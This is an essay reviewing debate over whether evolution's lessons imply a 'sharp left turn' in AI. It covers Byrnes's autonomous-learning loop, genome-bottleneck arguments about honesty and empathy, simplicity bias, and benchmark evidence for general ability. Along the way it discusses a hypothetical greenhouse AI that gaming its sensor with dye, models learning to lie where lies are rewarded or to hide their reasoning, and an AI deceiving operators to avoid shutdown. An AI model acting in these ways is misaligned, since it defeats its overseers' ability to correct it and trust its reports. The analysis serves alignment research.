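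In the comments on his 2023 essay, Pope had argued that an AI can learn autonomously only if it is better at telling its good outputs from its bad ones than at producing good ones. It can then produce many outputs, score them and train on the best. Byrnes accepted this but thought it left out how an AI's ability to judge its outputs can also improve.

Under Pope's condition, if judging is easier than doing in most fields, AIs should be able to improve themselves in most fields. The gap between judging and doing that makes Millidge hopeful about alignment would then also drive the growth in capabilities that worries Byrnes.

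They also disagree about how fast the loop could run. Pope expected an AI to need new data from experiments before it could get far in a new field. In an example from a commenter on his essay, each experiment takes three weeks to run. An AI takes an hour to choose one with a 75 percent chance of success, while a person takes a week to choose one with a 50 percent chance. The AI gets its 75 percent chance in about 21 days and the person gets a 50 percent chance in 28 days, so the AI is only about twice as productive, despite thinking far faster.

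Byrnes replied to Pope that scientists differ greatly in how much they learn from the same amount of measurement. He argued that good theories help people choose which experiments to do, and that in neuroscience, his own field, the data often already exist in papers that nobody has analysed properly. Both points are reasonable, but their weight will differ by field, since mathematics needs no laboratory and a drug trial has to wait for patients to respond.

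Another commenter on Pope's essay doubted that autonomous learning was special, arguing that developers would use human text as long as it was plentiful because models learned from it more efficiently. Byrnes asked the commenter to imagine having a week to think of a good AI experiment, and to compare reading random AI papers at exactly one second per word with being free to follow promising leads and reread confusing passages. The commenter agreed that a person would do much better the second way, but expected AI's ability to learn like this to improve gradually, as its other abilities do. Byrnes has since said that he too would bet on a transition more gradual than a single training run, perhaps lasting a couple of years, so his argument doesn't require the loop to start suddenly.

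Byrnes's argument also doesn't require AIs to design better AIs. When a reader of the 2025 review expected capabilities to grow smoothly with computing power, Byrnes replied that people today have basically the same brains as people did 100,000 years ago. AIs designing better AIs would correspond to early humans breeding cleverer children, and our ancestors built up science without doing that. He has in mind a system that becomes more capable by continuing to learn.

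In January 2025, Byrnes thought publicly available models lacked the full loop to any significant degree. They could often tell when an idea made no sense, but finding a mistake in a conversation didn't change their weights, so the discovery had no lasting effect. A person who finds a mistake can stop believing it, and scientists can take it out of the next textbook. He noted that, as far as he knew, AI had not yet proved a long-standing mathematical conjecture by itself. AI has since solved long-standing open problems in mathematics, which is strong evidence that it can generate and select ideas in that field, but weaker evidence about fields where nobody can check the answers so reliably.

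### A distribution shift of the AI's own making

The loop keeps making new actions possible. Byrnes calls the result a self-generated distribution shift. Other animals can cause one too, for example by digging holes that slowly change the soil they live in, but none has changed its situation as fast or as much as humans have.

The greenhouse AI shows how this can pull two goals apart. Suppose it can water the plants or fertilize them, and later invents a green dye:

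| Action | Effect on plant health | Effect on sensor reading |
|---|---|---|
| Water the plants | +2 | +2 |
| Fertilize them | +3 | +3 |
| Spray them with the new dye | −1 | +10 |

Until the AI invents the dye, it will fertilize the plants whether it wants healthy plants or high readings. After that, it will fertilize them only if it wants healthy plants. Its goal hasn't changed, but its behavior now shows which goal it had.

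The red lettuce came from outside, and developers could have added it to the training data, but they could not have added a dye that nobody had invented. The AI's skill at chemistry also holds up better than its goal, because an experiment will show whether the dye sticks to leaves, but none will show that the AI ought to care about the plants.

This mechanism doesn't depend on a genome. Gradient descent could have set every weight in the greenhouse AI directly, and the two goals would still have led to the same behavior until dye became available. The mechanism does require an AI that keeps discovering new options by itself, and it requires limited supervision, because developers who saw the AI dyeing leaves could stop it and train it not to.

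But the genome may still explain why human drives coped so badly with the shift. Byrnes has Ev design people on a blank sheet of paper with unlimited space, yet assumes she can't make them explicitly want genetic fitness. Real humans probably lack that goal because the genome had little room for it and our ancestors had no concept of fitness. Ev's designs don't have to fit in a genome, so the story assumes an effect of the genome bottleneck without including the bottleneck.

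A reader of the review took up this point, arguing that innate human drives respond mainly to simple sensory signals because that is what DNA has room to specify. Goals that refer to concepts should carry over better to new situations, since concepts group cases that look different but have something in common. Another reader contrasted Ev's few crude drives with everything a language model reads about human values, such as court rulings, philosophy books and millions of personal stories. Developers may therefore be able to do what Ev couldn't and make an AI care about the right concept directly.

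Byrnes had considered this possibility. He leaned toward pessimism and would say only that it was not certain to end in disaster. An AI that runs the loop for long enough will keep revising its picture of the world, and its old concepts may stop fitting. People have had this problem too. The meaning of "mother" was clear enough until doctors could place one woman's egg in another woman's womb, and then courts had to decide which woman was the mother. An AI that wants human flourishing might face many such decisions, some of them about things no person has thought of. Ev never tried to fix a learned concept as a permanent goal, so her story offers no guidance here, and Byrnes had no precedent for his pessimism.

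### Whether people can keep up

AI developers don't have to stay away for 100,000 years, as Ev did. In the comments on Pope's essay, a critic had argued that an AI wouldn't have to run completely unsupervised for things to go wrong. It could change too fast for corrections to arrive in time, or it could act so that the corrections had no effect. Pope replied that developers, unlike evolution, can check an AI and step in whenever they want. That reply addresses the danger of late corrections better than the danger of ineffective ones.

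Byrnes considered supervision during use the most important difference between Ev's situation and ours. He thought testing before release was less useful. He has watched people all his life and has direct access to at least one human mind, but he still can't say what humanity will be like in the distant future. Similarly, testers can't check how an AI chief executive will respond to ideas it hasn't had yet.

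The simplest form of supervision keeps people involved at every step. If the greenhouse AI proposes spraying the plants with green dye, its operators will refuse, even though none could have come up with the idea themselves. This case supports Millidge's argument best, because people only have to judge the idea. A commenter on the review suggested that the danger depends on how long a system runs between corrections. Byrnes replied that there would definitely be no sharp left turn of the kind he had in mind if AIs were continuously corrected and always had the same concepts and abilities as their supervisors.

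That is a large concession, and it makes much of the dispute about what developers will build. Byrnes expects them to build AIs that run the whole loop alone, because such AIs will be able to do more. He also expects competition to favour the less obedient ones, which will make more money and control more resources. People worked closely with language models in early 2025 because the models couldn't work without them, so he didn't think this would last.

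He saw a related mistake in plans to have AIs solve alignment. AI tools might make human researchers 50 percent more productive without running the loop themselves. But people who hoped for a tenfold gain, or for AIs to replace the researchers, were assuming that AIs could already do open-ended research. Once AIs could do that, the dangerous transition would already have happened, so the solution would come too late to prepare for it.

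Other optimists expect a well-motivated AI to stay that way even when nobody checks each step. They expect an AI designing a protein to use its creativity on the protein. Byrnes asked what would stop it from also looking for creative ways to satisfy its own drives, as people did with video games. In a 2023 discussion with Holden Karnofsky, a co-founder of Open Philanthropy, Soares had argued that this kind of research requires an AI to think about its own thinking, which leads it to rethink its goals. Byrnes wasn't sure this was right. He thought the outcome would depend on how developers had trained the AI, and that it was neither safe by default nor doomed.

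He also doubted that obedience would be enough. Governments fund research on dangerous viruses even though, in his view, the risk of a leak far outweighs the benefits, and an obedient AI would help them do it. To talk them out of it, an AI would need better judgement than theirs, which it couldn't get by copying their preferences.

One reader suggested asking an obedient AI what would happen under each plan and letting people choose. Byrnes answered that the AI would still have to decide what was worth mentioning and which comparisons were fair. This problem is most serious when the AI understands much more than the people it advises. It also arises with human experts, and people have ways to deal with it, such as asking several experts. These work less well if all the advisers are copies of one system.

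Byrnes offered one way around the difficulty, which he called a cop-out. Developers could give AIs social and moral drives much like ours and then accept whatever the AIs came to want. Parents do something like this with every new generation. But parents have some idea of what to expect, because their children have human brains. Byrnes didn't think current training methods would produce anything similar by default.

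### Long chains of thought

In late 2024 OpenAI released o1, a model trained to write out a long chain of thought before answering. A reader of Pope's essay asked whether such models had brought back two-level optimization, with training as the outer process and the chain of thought as an inner process that searches for a solution. The reader thought extremely long chains of thought on hard problems came close to meeting all three of Pope's conditions: the inner learner's training signal leaves out human values, it has far more optimizing power than the outer process, and it is unsupervised.

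Another reader, who had given up the evolutionary comparison because of Pope's essay, pointed out two differences. Evolution can't write what an animal saw or thought into its offspring's genome, but gradient descent can update a model on both the text of its reasoning and whether its answer was right. A new brain also has to learn everything from scratch, whereas a model starts each chain of thought with the same trained weights, which already contain a representation of human values.

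Developers who can grade a model's reasoning don't have to leave the inner process unsupervised. They may not want to grade it, though, because heavy training against the reasoning text can teach the model to hide what it is doing. The second reader also expected developers to replace readable text with unreadable internal states, because human language is unlikely to be the best medium for every problem. Gradient descent could still adjust the weights, but people would find it much harder to decide which thoughts to discourage.

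The model's starting knowledge matters for the condition about human values because it makes the intended goal easier to learn. But the model may not use that knowledge, especially if its reward depends only on correctly answering a math problem.

Pope's second condition, about optimizing power, is the hardest to meet. Suppose a model writes 50,000 tokens (words or parts of words) while working on a problem. Even if each token counts as a learning step, Pope's figure of 1.2 billion steps for a brain in one generation is 24,000 times as large. The second reader noted that a lifetime could instead be compared with all the chains of thought in training. That comparison would include far more tokens, but gradient descent also updates the weights many times during training, so the outer process would no longer have far less optimizing power than the inner one.

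On balance, the second reader is right that a chain of thought is unlike an animal's life, but the first reader's observation fits Byrnes's loop better than it fits Pope's conditions. During this kind of training, a model generates many chains of thought, an automatic check selects the ones that reach the right answer, and gradient descent builds what worked into the weights. All three parts of the loop are present wherever answers are easy to check. Byrnes observed that the resulting skill carried over to new scientific problems, though he had heard that it did not help with poetry. While training continues, developers can add rewards for good behavior to the same process. They lose that advantage if the system keeps accumulating discoveries after training ends, for example in notes it writes for its own later use.

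### The 2022 premises without evolution

Byrnes's version keeps most of the 2022 argument, but it relies on different facts:

| 2022 premise | In Byrnes's version | What it now depends on |
|---|---|---|
| 1. Powerful AI must act far from its training | Stronger, because the AI creates the new situations itself | Whether AIs run the whole loop |
| 2. Training on a measure does not make it the goal | Kept, with less support | Whether developers can make an AI care about a concept it has learned |
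| 3. Training corrects beliefs more than goals | Kept | Whether the AI goes on learning after people stop correcting its goals |
| 4. Skills have a shared core and goals do not | The loop takes the place of the core | Whether discernment works across fields |
| 5. General skills work against trained limits | Left open | Whether open-ended research makes an AI rethink its goals |
| 6. Skills can grow fast and outside training | Growth outside training kept, speed optional | Whether people can follow what the AI discovers |

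The premise about beliefs and goals holds up best. It never depended on a genome, and Byrnes explains more clearly than Yudkowsky did when it should matter. As long as people correct an AI's goals about as often as feedback from the world corrects its beliefs, its goals can keep up. The danger comes when the AI keeps learning from the world without people correcting its goals. Even then, the contrast is sharpest in fields where results clearly show whether a belief is right. In law or politics, an AI's beliefs might also go uncorrected for a long time, so its capabilities would have less of an advantage.

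The premise about measures and goals has lost the most support. Yudkowsky's evidence for it was the human case, and Byrnes agrees that this case reveals little about any particular training method. Ev can't replace that evidence because Byrnes invented her. Her story shows that a careful designer could be surprised, but not how often real developers would be, which depends on what trained networks learn to pursue.

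Byrnes's treatment of the fifth premise makes his version less alarming than the original. In Soares's story about OpenMind, the AI starts deceiving its operators because it has worked out that shutdown would interfere with its aims. Ev's humans aren't resisting her, and most have never thought about her. They found things they liked better than what she had planned for them. An AI that drifted this way might not hide anything, so its supervisors would have a better chance of noticing, provided they could still understand what it was doing.

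## 2025 to 2026: whether losing the genomic bottleneck makes goals harder to set

Most early replies to Pope treated the genome as irrelevant. Yudkowsky has also defended the comparison by arguing that the genome matters. He accepts that natural selection had to work through a very small genome and that gradient descent does not, but he thinks this difference makes AI more dangerous, because the small genome helps explain why people are kind and honest. A process without that limit could produce an AI that behaves like a decent person in training without caring about anyone.

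Yudkowsky explained this to Scott Alexander in *Alexander and Yudkowsky on AGI goals*, a conversation published in January 2023. He and Soares developed it further in the online resources for their September 2025 book, *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*.

### Why people wince at each other's pain

Alexander said that a child punished for stealing could learn "don't steal" or "don't get caught stealing", and that most children seem to learn at least some of the first lesson. He asked why an AI wouldn't do the same.

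Yudkowsky answered that children are born with the parts for building a conscience. He compared them to animals that grow thicker fur in cold weather. The cold contains no instructions for making fur, and an animal of another species might grow none. Growing fur in response to cold takes more inborn machinery than growing it regardless, because the animal must also sense the cold. He thinks a moral upbringing similarly works on children because their brains are ready to respond to it.

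Those parts had to fit in the genome. Yudkowsky supposed that 90 percent of it is junk and that a tenth of the rest wires the brain, which leaves 7.5 megabytes, or one bit for every 1.7 million synapses. New parts also arrive slowly, because even a good mutation takes hundreds or thousands of generations to spread through a population, and only then can other mutations reliably build on it. Selection therefore makes new devices out of existing parts.

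His main example is empathy. Our ancestors gained from doing each other favours, which is easier when you know what the other person would like. They could already predict other people by using their own brains to imagine being them. A very simple addition made them feel some of what they imagined, which is why people wince when they see someone drop a rock on their own foot.

*Human Values Are Contingent*, one of the book's online resources, argues that an AI can't easily take this shortcut. One ape's brain is a good model of another's, but an AI has no toes or pain signals, so it has to learn about a stubbed toe as a fact about something unlike itself.

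Alexander suggested that a conscience might lack the clause "unless I won't get caught" for a similar reason. Perhaps our distant ancestors weren't smart enough to use it well, so selection made them actually moral, and we inherited the result. Yudkowsky saw this as part of a much wider pattern, in which selection instills particular instincts instead of leaving animals to work out what helps them reproduce. But he said people arguably do have an imperfect version of the clause, since children test what they can get away with.

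The evidence for these inborn parts is mixed. Yudkowsky cited the Wason selection task, in which people see four cards and a rule such as "if one side shows an even number, the other side is red," and must choose which cards to turn over to check the rule. Most people do badly, but they do much better when the rule is about under-age drinking. The usual explanation is that humans have an inborn ability to detect cheats. A reader of the transcript tried the puzzle on one of OpenAI's language models. It failed the card version ten times out of ten, but solved a version about keeping one's hand off a hot stove nine times out of ten.

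The test was informal, and the model may have picked up the pattern from human writing. Still, a network without a genome did better on the familiar version, even though that version had nothing to do with cheating. Yudkowsky and Soares call their own history of empathy a guess and an oversimplification.

Alexander also asked why engineers couldn't find out how evolution built human morality and give AIs the same design. Yudkowsky replied that no amount of gradient descent on a huge network would produce anything like an evolved human. Several readers thought he had missed the point, because nobody was suggesting that gradient descent should discover the 7.5 megabytes. Engineers would write them, as they already write the code that sets a network's layout and rewards. The harder problem is that nobody knows what to write. Yudkowsky said people know very little about how genes build empathy,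 and that human morality came out of a long contest between deceivers and those trying to detect them, which neither side quite won. That is a good reason not to expect a copy soon, but it would apply to any training method because it comes from ignorance about brains.

### Friendship as a compact solution

In *Deep Differences Between AIs and Evolved Species*, another of the book's resources, Yudkowsky and Soares apply this reasoning to friendship and honesty. Our ancestors did better if others saw them as good friends. A genome is too small to hold a complete guide to faking friendship, but a few genes can make someone a real friend, and a real friend usually looks like one. Honesty has a similar history, because people had to appear honest long before they were clever enough to judge when a lie was safe.

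Gradient descent can store an enormous number of separate patterns of conversation. Yudkowsky and Soares grant that it tends toward simpler solutions, but they say it "casts a far, far wider net." They would not expect gradient descent to make an AI honest in the way some people are, even if the AI grew up in exactly the environment that shaped humans.

A small calculation shows how this could work. Suppose a creature meets 1,000 kinds of situations. Honesty earns it one point in 900 of them, and a lie would earn it one point in the other 100. The rule "be honest" takes 100 bits to store, and each exception takes another 20. Let λ be the cost of storing one bit, measured in points. An exception is worth storing only if

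20λ < 1

Suppose λ is 0.2 in a crowded genome. Each exception then adds 1 point but incurs a penalty of 4, so selection leaves it out and the creature is honest in every situation. If λ is 0.001 in a large network, the penalty falls to 0.02 points, so training includes all 100 exceptions and the network lies whenever lying raises its score.

The numbers are invented, but the argument does require that lies earn points. If trainers never rewarded a lie, even a tiny penalty per bit would keep the exceptions out, and both processes would arrive at the same honest rule. Trainers do sometimes reward lies, because they can't always recognize them. Extra room is therefore dangerous when the grading is faulty, but it helps when the grading is good, because a network can also store exceptions its designers want, such as speaking a villain's lines in a play without deceiving the person who asked for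 the scene.

It is also unclear how high λ was for our ancestors. If selection badly needed space, it is odd that 90 percent of the genome should be junk, as Yudkowsky assumes. A LessWrong commenter made this objection to an earlier version of his argument, reasoning that if passing on more information had been useful, evolution would have found a way. Yudkowsky and Soares have a better answer, which is that selection could add only a handful of bits per generation, however much space was free. They describe a limit that would still have made long lists of exceptions hard to evolve.

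A deeper difficulty is that natural selection optimized for inclusive genetic fitness, not kindness. Hubinger and colleagues used the small size of the genome to explain why people ended up with a dislike of pain instead of the goal of maximizing fitness. Kindness toward strangers who can never return a favour is another departure from that goal, although most people are glad of it. So the bottleneck made it harder for selection to instil the goal it was optimizing for. Without a bottleneck, an AI is less likely to become kind in the way humans did, but it doesn't follow that developers will find it harder to give an AI a goal they are aiming at directly.

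The bottleneck was also not enough to make animals kind. Yudkowsky and Soares point out that lions kill other lions' cubs, even though lions have the same bottleneck. Yudkowsky and Soares also imagine aliens who were good at arithmetic before they lived in large groups, and who care about one another strictly according to how many genes they share. Their account therefore implies that human kindness depended on a particular social life and stage of intelligence as well as on a small genome.

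Their most convincing reason to doubt that an AI's kindness is real doesn't depend on the bottleneck. They compare a language model to someone locked in a box who spends trillions of hours learning to predict a conversation between two aliens. That person could learn exactly what the aliens say when drunk without ever being drunk. Similarly, a model can learn what people say about betraying a friend without becoming anyone's friend.

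### Simplicity without a genome

The argument also assumes that natural selection favours simple solutions much more strongly than gradient descent does. In another podcast interview in 2023, Yudkowsky compared the bottleneck with a common method for keeping networks simple, which adds the sum of the squared weights to the error so that training prefers small weights. He thought the method's effect was negligible compared with the bottleneck's, because so little information can enter the genome in a generation. The LessWrong reader who had told others that alignment was about generalization, not fine control, disagreed because neural networks have many other sources of simplicity bias.

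One source is the number of ways a network can produce each result. Suppose a simple rule works whenever ten particular weights are roughly right, a more complicated rule needs twenty, and a random weight has a one in ten chance of being right. Random weights will then produce the simple rule ten billion times as often. Training doesn't choose weights at random, but it is more likely to find a solution that a large share of the possible weight settings produce. *Sometimes less is more* (2026) cites earlier work that found simple solutions to be abundant in this way.

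Keeping weights small may also favor simple patterns more than Yudkowsky allowed. The Kolmogorov complexity of a pattern is the length of the shortest computer program that produces it. *Minimum Neural Weight Norm = Kolmogorov Complexity* (2026) reports that the standard practice of minimizing the overall size of a network's weights already very strongly favors patterns with short programs. This makes the method hard to dismiss as trivial, but it doesn't settle how simple real models are, because ordinary training may not get close to the smallest possible weights.

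Extra capacity doesn't seem to remove the bias toward simplicity either. Transformers, the kind of network behind most large language models, typically learn simple relationships between their inputs before complicated ones, according to *Understanding the Implicit Biases of Design Choices for Time Series Foundation Models* (2025). Larger networks often have an additional bias toward simplicity, even though they could represent far more complicated solutions. *Noise Stability of Transformer Models* (2026) describes a related pattern, in which the outputs of several language models, including GPT-2, depend on only a small part of the input.

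The strength of the simplicity bias varies with the training method. *Data Distribution as a Lever for Guiding Optimizers Toward Superior Generalization* (2026) compares gradient descent with a variant called SAM, which favors weights that still work well when they are changed slightly. Transformers trained with SAM show a weaker bias and generalize better. So developers have some control over the bias, and a stronger bias isn't always better.

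The bias is sometimes harmful. *Sometimes less is more* builds on a finding that the bias is so extreme in transformers that researchers can construct noisy data from which the networks fail to learn. The tasks included parity, where the network must report whether an odd number of certain digits are ones. The paper also reviews earlier work which found that networks may rely on a simple clue even when a more complicated one predicts better. That work also found that two common remedies, combining several networks and training on deliberately difficult examples, struggle to fix this.

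For the greenhouse AI, "get a high sensor reading" may well be a simpler goal than "keep the plants healthy", in which case a stronger simplicity bias would make the AI more likely to learn the proxy. The human taste for sugar is a similarly simple solution. Yudkowsky and Soares need simplicity to favour real friendship over its imitation, but that depends on which is simpler for the particular learner.

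Nobody has a general answer to that, partly because a solution's simplicity depends on the language used to describe it. *Minimum Neural Weight Norm = Kolmogorov Complexity* identifies this as the main limitation of the theory it builds on, since a suitable programming language can make almost anything short. Wincing at another's pain takes few genes because the genes can build on an ape's brain. Concern for people may or may not be a similarly short addition to a language model that was trained on millions of descriptions of pain.

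Even the link between simplicity and good generalization lacks a firm basis. *Benign interpolation and Occam's razor* (2026) surveys attempts to explain why large networks do well on new examples despite fitting their training data perfectly. Classical theory proves that choosing from a simple class of models leads to good generalization. The newer explanations rely on the simplicity of the individual model that training finds, and the survey found no comparable proof that this kind of simplicity leads to good generalization.

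In *My Objections to “We’re All Gonna Die with Eliezer Yudkowsky”*, Pope doubted that anyone could compare evolution and AI training on this point, since evolution shaped a learning process and not a finished mind. A short genome can build a brain that later learns very complicated habits, so he is right that the length of a genome doesn't measure how simple an adult's goals are. Yudkowsky can still argue that the inborn drives behind those goals had to be simple, which is all that his account of empathy depends on.

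### Squeezing trained networks through a bottleneck

Researchers can test some of this by comparing an artificial network that has a bottleneck with one that has none. Shuvaev and colleagues did so with their digit reader, whose weights came from a small "genome" network, and with networks that recognized pictures and controlled simulated bodies. Each neuron in the large network has a binary label. The "genome" network takes the labels of two neurons and outputs the strength of the connection between them.

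Training alternated between the two. The large network first trained on its task for a while. The small one then learned to approximate the resulting weights, and its approximation became the large network's next starting point. The researchers repeated this 500 times in the image experiments. They describe the aim as minimizing

J = E₀(G) + λH(G)

where G is the "genome", E₀ is the large network's error before it has any training of its own, H is the amount of information in the "genome", and λ sets the price of that information, as in the honesty example. In practice they fixed the size of the "genome" and minimized the error.

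The networks kept much of their skill under heavy compression. The digit network still got 79 percent right when its "genome" was about a thousandth of the network's size. On small colour photographs of things like cats and aeroplanes, a network with a "genome" 92 times smaller than itself got 76 percent right before further training, compared with 89 percent for a fully trained network. In one video game, starting performance stayed nearly perfect until the "genome" was about 3,500 times smaller than the network.

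The evidence that compression made those skills more general is less consistent. When the researchers moved only the first layer of the photograph network to a new task, reading house numbers, the network reached 50 percent accuracy after 3.2 passes through the data with a compressed layer and 4.8 with an uncompressed one. When they moved all nine layers, compression made no difference. Moving only the last two compressed layers was worse than starting from scratch, because those layers were too closely fitted to the original pictures. A bottleneck can therefore pick out features that are useful elsewhere, such as the edges and textures early layers tend to detect, but it doesn't make everything it preserves general.

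The result most relevant to goals came from a simulated cheetah rewarded for moving forward quickly. Without compression, the cheetah often learned to tumble on its head or glide along on its back, which earned about as much reward as running. With a "genome" about a fifth of the network's size, it learned only ordinary running. When gravity was then made 50 percent stronger, both versions did badly at first. The compressed one recovered within several hundred attempts, while the other took much longer because it had to unlearn its tricks.

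This fits Yudkowsky and Soares's argument well. Where a trick and the natural solution earned about the same reward, the bottleneck produced the natural one. But the experiment used one task, a small network and only a few runs, and the difference was in how the cheetah moved. A cheetah that runs and one that slides on its back are both doing what they are rewarded for. To test goals, researchers would train a system on cases where the intended goal and a proxy lead to the same behavior, then use cases where they lead to different behavior to see whether compression changed which one it pursued. Shuvaev and colleagues didn't do this. In the two-weight greenhouse model, compressing both weights into a single number still left the AI relying on the sensor.

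The experiment also leaves out part of what made the genome a bottleneck. Gradient descent trained both networks, and the "genome" learned directly from what the large network had learned, which the researchers call biologically unrealistic. This means AI developers can add a bottleneck and keep their usual training method, if one does turn out to improve goals.

### Shallow patterns and the shared core

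Yudkowsky and Soares use the same difference to explain why the language models of 2024 seemed shallow to them. Gradient descent can absorb far more from a thousand batches of text than selection can in a thousand generations, but the models could do only a limited amount of sequential thinking. Meta's Llama 3.1 405B has 126 layers with about four steps in each, or roughly 500 steps for each word or part of a word it produces. To think for longer, it has to write something down and continue from there.

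They therefore suspected that Llama was mostly a huge collection of fairly shallow memorized patterns. *The Shallowness of Current AIs*, another of the book's resources, lists a few signs of such shallowness. Anthropic's Claude 3.7 Sonnet got stuck in loops while playing a Pokémon game. Language models also gave the famous trick answer to a well-known riddle about a doctor even after someone had changed the riddle to remove the trick.

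This is in tension with the 2022 argument that varied training pushes a system toward a simple set of reasoning skills that works almost everywhere. That push is weaker if gradient descent has room for millions of separate patterns. As in the honesty calculation, a network with ample storage can keep a special method for each kind of problem and has less need for a general one. Yudkowsky and Soares can't easily say that ample storage makes friendliness piecemeal without doing the same to skills.

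They call the claim a "wild guess" and say the patterns overlap and work together, alongside some structures that are really deeper. The guess covers only the models of 2024, which they place somewhere near a beaver building a dam, a feat they consider impressive. By August 2025, newer models seemed less shallow to them. They noted that models trained to reason at length get around the limit on steps by reading their own earlier output, and they also mention AI's gold-medal results at the International Mathematical Olympiad. A footnote adds that natural selection can sometimes find deeper tricks than gradient descent because it can change how an organism is built, while gradient descent fills in a fixed layout.

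The two claims may still be compatible if skills and goals respond differently to harder training. When a memorized method fails on a problem that doesn't fit it, the failure pushes gradient descent toward a more general method. A habit of seeming friendly, however, may keep getting full reward. Developers who train on harder and harder problems could then get a shared core of skills without a coherent, friendly goal. This returns to the 2022 premise that training corrects mistakes in reasoning more than it corrects goals. It also requires the shared core to come from the difficulty and variety of the training, without a bottleneck.

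There is also less reason to expect one hidden goal in a network made of many separate patterns. It might answer medical questions honestly, flatter users about their poetry and handle other people's computer files carelessly. Such a system would cause developers trouble, but it would not be the single-minded planner of the OpenMind story unless something later unified its habits around one goal.

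### Breeding as the closer comparison

In June 2022 Paul Christiano, an alignment researcher who helped develop reinforcement learning from human feedback, replied to *AGI ruin* with *Where I agree and disagree with Eliezer*. He considered natural selection a fairly weak analogy for AI training because people can shape training deliberately, and he suggested animal breeding instead. He thought humans bred to be friendly and willing to accept correction would quite likely stay that way across the range of current human behavior. If the smartest of these friendly humans kept running the breeding programme carefully, he thought it might break down only far beyond current human abilities.

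Christiano gave little argument for this, and he did not claim that training is safe. In the same list, he agreed that an AI imitating what someone would do if they were trying to be nice might learn to model the process that produced its data rather than acquire a general habit of niceness.

Yudkowsky responded to a similar idea in the interview where he dismissed small weights. The interviewer imagined a tribe that killed its power-seekers early and let its cooperative members have more children. Yudkowsky said such breeding works better when the breeders are smarter than the animals they breed, and when the animals stay in the environment where they were bred. Christiano's version partly addresses the first concern, since his breeders improve along with the people they breed. He also expected developers to keep training their systems as intelligence gradually increased, so that no single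 step would put a system in situations drastically different from its training, which addresses the second.

After the book appeared, a critic on LessWrong asked why it didn't answer Christiano. An employee of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, replying in a personal capacity, used tigers as an example. Their prey has trouble telling orange from green, so selection could hide tigers from deer while leaving them bright orange to human eyes. Training may likewise determine the traits that developers measure and leave others unconstrained. Even dog breeders, who began with a familiar animal and a clear aim, produced pugs that struggle to breathe.

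The critic answered that this left out simplicity bias. Many different networks may pass the same test, but training is far more likely to find some of them than others, so counting the bad ones proves little. The real difficulty is knowing which training data will produce the desired behavior. The critic added that developers can supply billions of examples of the right output, while nobody could breed a dog to speak fluent English. The employee accepted that the bias was real but thought it too weak to rely on, and wanted developers to show that they knew how to choose the data. After that, they disagreed mostly about who had the burden of proof.

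A January 2026 LessWrong post developed the breeding comparison at length. Its author thought it a mistake to judge people by how well they serve genetic fitness in every possible environment, since selection acted only in particular ones. The author considered dogs a better test because people chose both their surroundings and the traits to breed for. Over thousands of years, dogs have become calmer than wolves, with smaller adrenal glands and lower stress hormones, and they respond strongly to human faces. Many breeds hardly ever attack people unprompted, and most of the exceptions are breeds that people wanted to be aggressive.

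AI developers likewise choose the text a model reads and the behavior that earns a reward. Parents have much less control. They can reward a child for telling the truth, but they can't stop the child's own brain from rewarding a successful lie.

A vastly intelligent dog might prefer owners who played with it more than people do and replace humanity with them, so the author didn't claim that dogs prove alignment is easy. This is another case of self-generated distribution shift, but with a loving animal instead of an indifferent one. The author thought breeders could guard against it by selecting for better goals as the dogs became cleverer. That amounts to Christiano's programme and relies on the breeders noticing problems in time.

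The post's strongest point, which Pope had also made, is that an AI can have a concept of the intended goal during training. A dog's genome contains no concept of what people want from a companion, so breeders had to select for cruder traits such as low aggression. *How human-like do safe AI motivations need to be* likewise argues that concepts such as honesty and helpfulness are more likely to structure models' motives because models encounter them very early.

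A large network has room for a detailed concept of honesty and for many ways of faking it. Natural selection, working through the genome, could give people neither, only feelings that happened to make them fairly honest. Without the genomic bottleneck, training can therefore produce a wider range of goals, both honest and deceptive. Which one a model acquires depends on what its training rewards and how the network generalizes from that training.

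The January post conceded that a model can represent a goal without pursuing it. A model could memorize its developers' whole account of how it should behave and still play a hostile character convincingly, and narrow training can sometimes change a model's character far more widely than developers intended. Still, the author thought developers had connected concepts to behavior in some cases. Models trained to help people in distress can recognize an irrational belief and gently question it. When they fail, they usually confirm the delusion, which the author attributed to another aim of their training, making people enjoy talking to them.

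## Evidence that trained networks share a core of general ability

If Soares is right that capabilities have an attractor well, training a network on many different tasks should give it reasoning skills that also work on unfamiliar tasks. Most replies to Pope assumed this and argued about goals. But if gradient descent only gives a network separate skills, its capabilities have no special tendency to generalize, and half of the proposed mechanism for the sharp left turn is missing.

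Most of the evidence comes from benchmarks, which are standard sets of questions or tasks. Models that do well on one benchmark usually do well on others. Epoch AI, a research group that tracks AI progress, compared the rankings of the same models across pairs of benchmarks, using a correlation where 1 means identical rankings and 0 means unrelated ones. The median correlation was 0.73. It was 0.79 for pairs of the same type, such as two math tests, and still 0.68 for pairs of different types.

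### Finding a general factor

Researchers often summarize such scores with principal component analysis. They make a table with a row for each model and a column for each benchmark, then find the weighted sum of the columns that captures the most variation among models. This sum is the first principal component. The second captures the most of the remaining variation, and so on.

The calculation is easy if there are n benchmarks, all with the same amount of variation and the same correlation r between every pair. The first component then weights all the benchmarks equally, and its share of the total variation is

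(1 + (n − 1)r) / n

If three benchmarks have pairwise correlations of 0.7, the first principal component captures 2.4 / 3, or 80 percent, of the variance in their standardized scores. If they are uncorrelated, it captures one third, the same as a single benchmark would. A large first component therefore only reflects the correlation between the benchmarks and doesn't explain it.

Ruan (2024), in *Observational Scaling Laws and the Predictability of Language Model Performance*, found that a few such dimensions were enough to describe about 100 publicly available models. Model families differed mainly in how efficiently they turned computing power into capability. Simple tests could predict how well GPT-4 would do as an agent on tasks with many steps. Abilities that had seemed to appear suddenly in large models followed smooth S-shaped curves that could be predicted from small models. This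 last result is evidence against the 2022 premise that skills may improve sharply without warning, at least for the skills that benchmarks measured in 2024.

In November 2025, Epoch AI's *Benchmark Scores = General Capability + Claudiness* repeated the analysis with many more benchmarks. The first component captured about half of the variation in scores. All its weights were positive and fairly similar, so a model that scored well on graduate-level science questions also tended to score well on programming and puzzles. To test which components were meaningful, the researcher compared them with components from random data of the same size. The first was far larger than chance would produce, the second was borderline, and the rest looked like noise.

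The second component favored models that were good at agent tasks, such as operating a desktop computer, but bad at advanced math and understanding video. A colleague who saw the list said it was Claude, Anthropic's family of models. Claude models held the top five places on this component and OpenAI's models held the bottom five, which is why it is called "Claudiness".

The share of one half is approximate. Few models have taken every test, so the researcher filled the gaps with scores from the most similar models. This may make the table look more orderly than complete data would.

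By the autumn of 2026 the same difference between the two companies was still visible. Epoch combines benchmark scores into one number, the Epoch Capabilities Index. Epoch AI relates the index to each benchmark through an S-shaped curve, which one can write as

expected score = 1 / (1 + e^(−a(C − D)))

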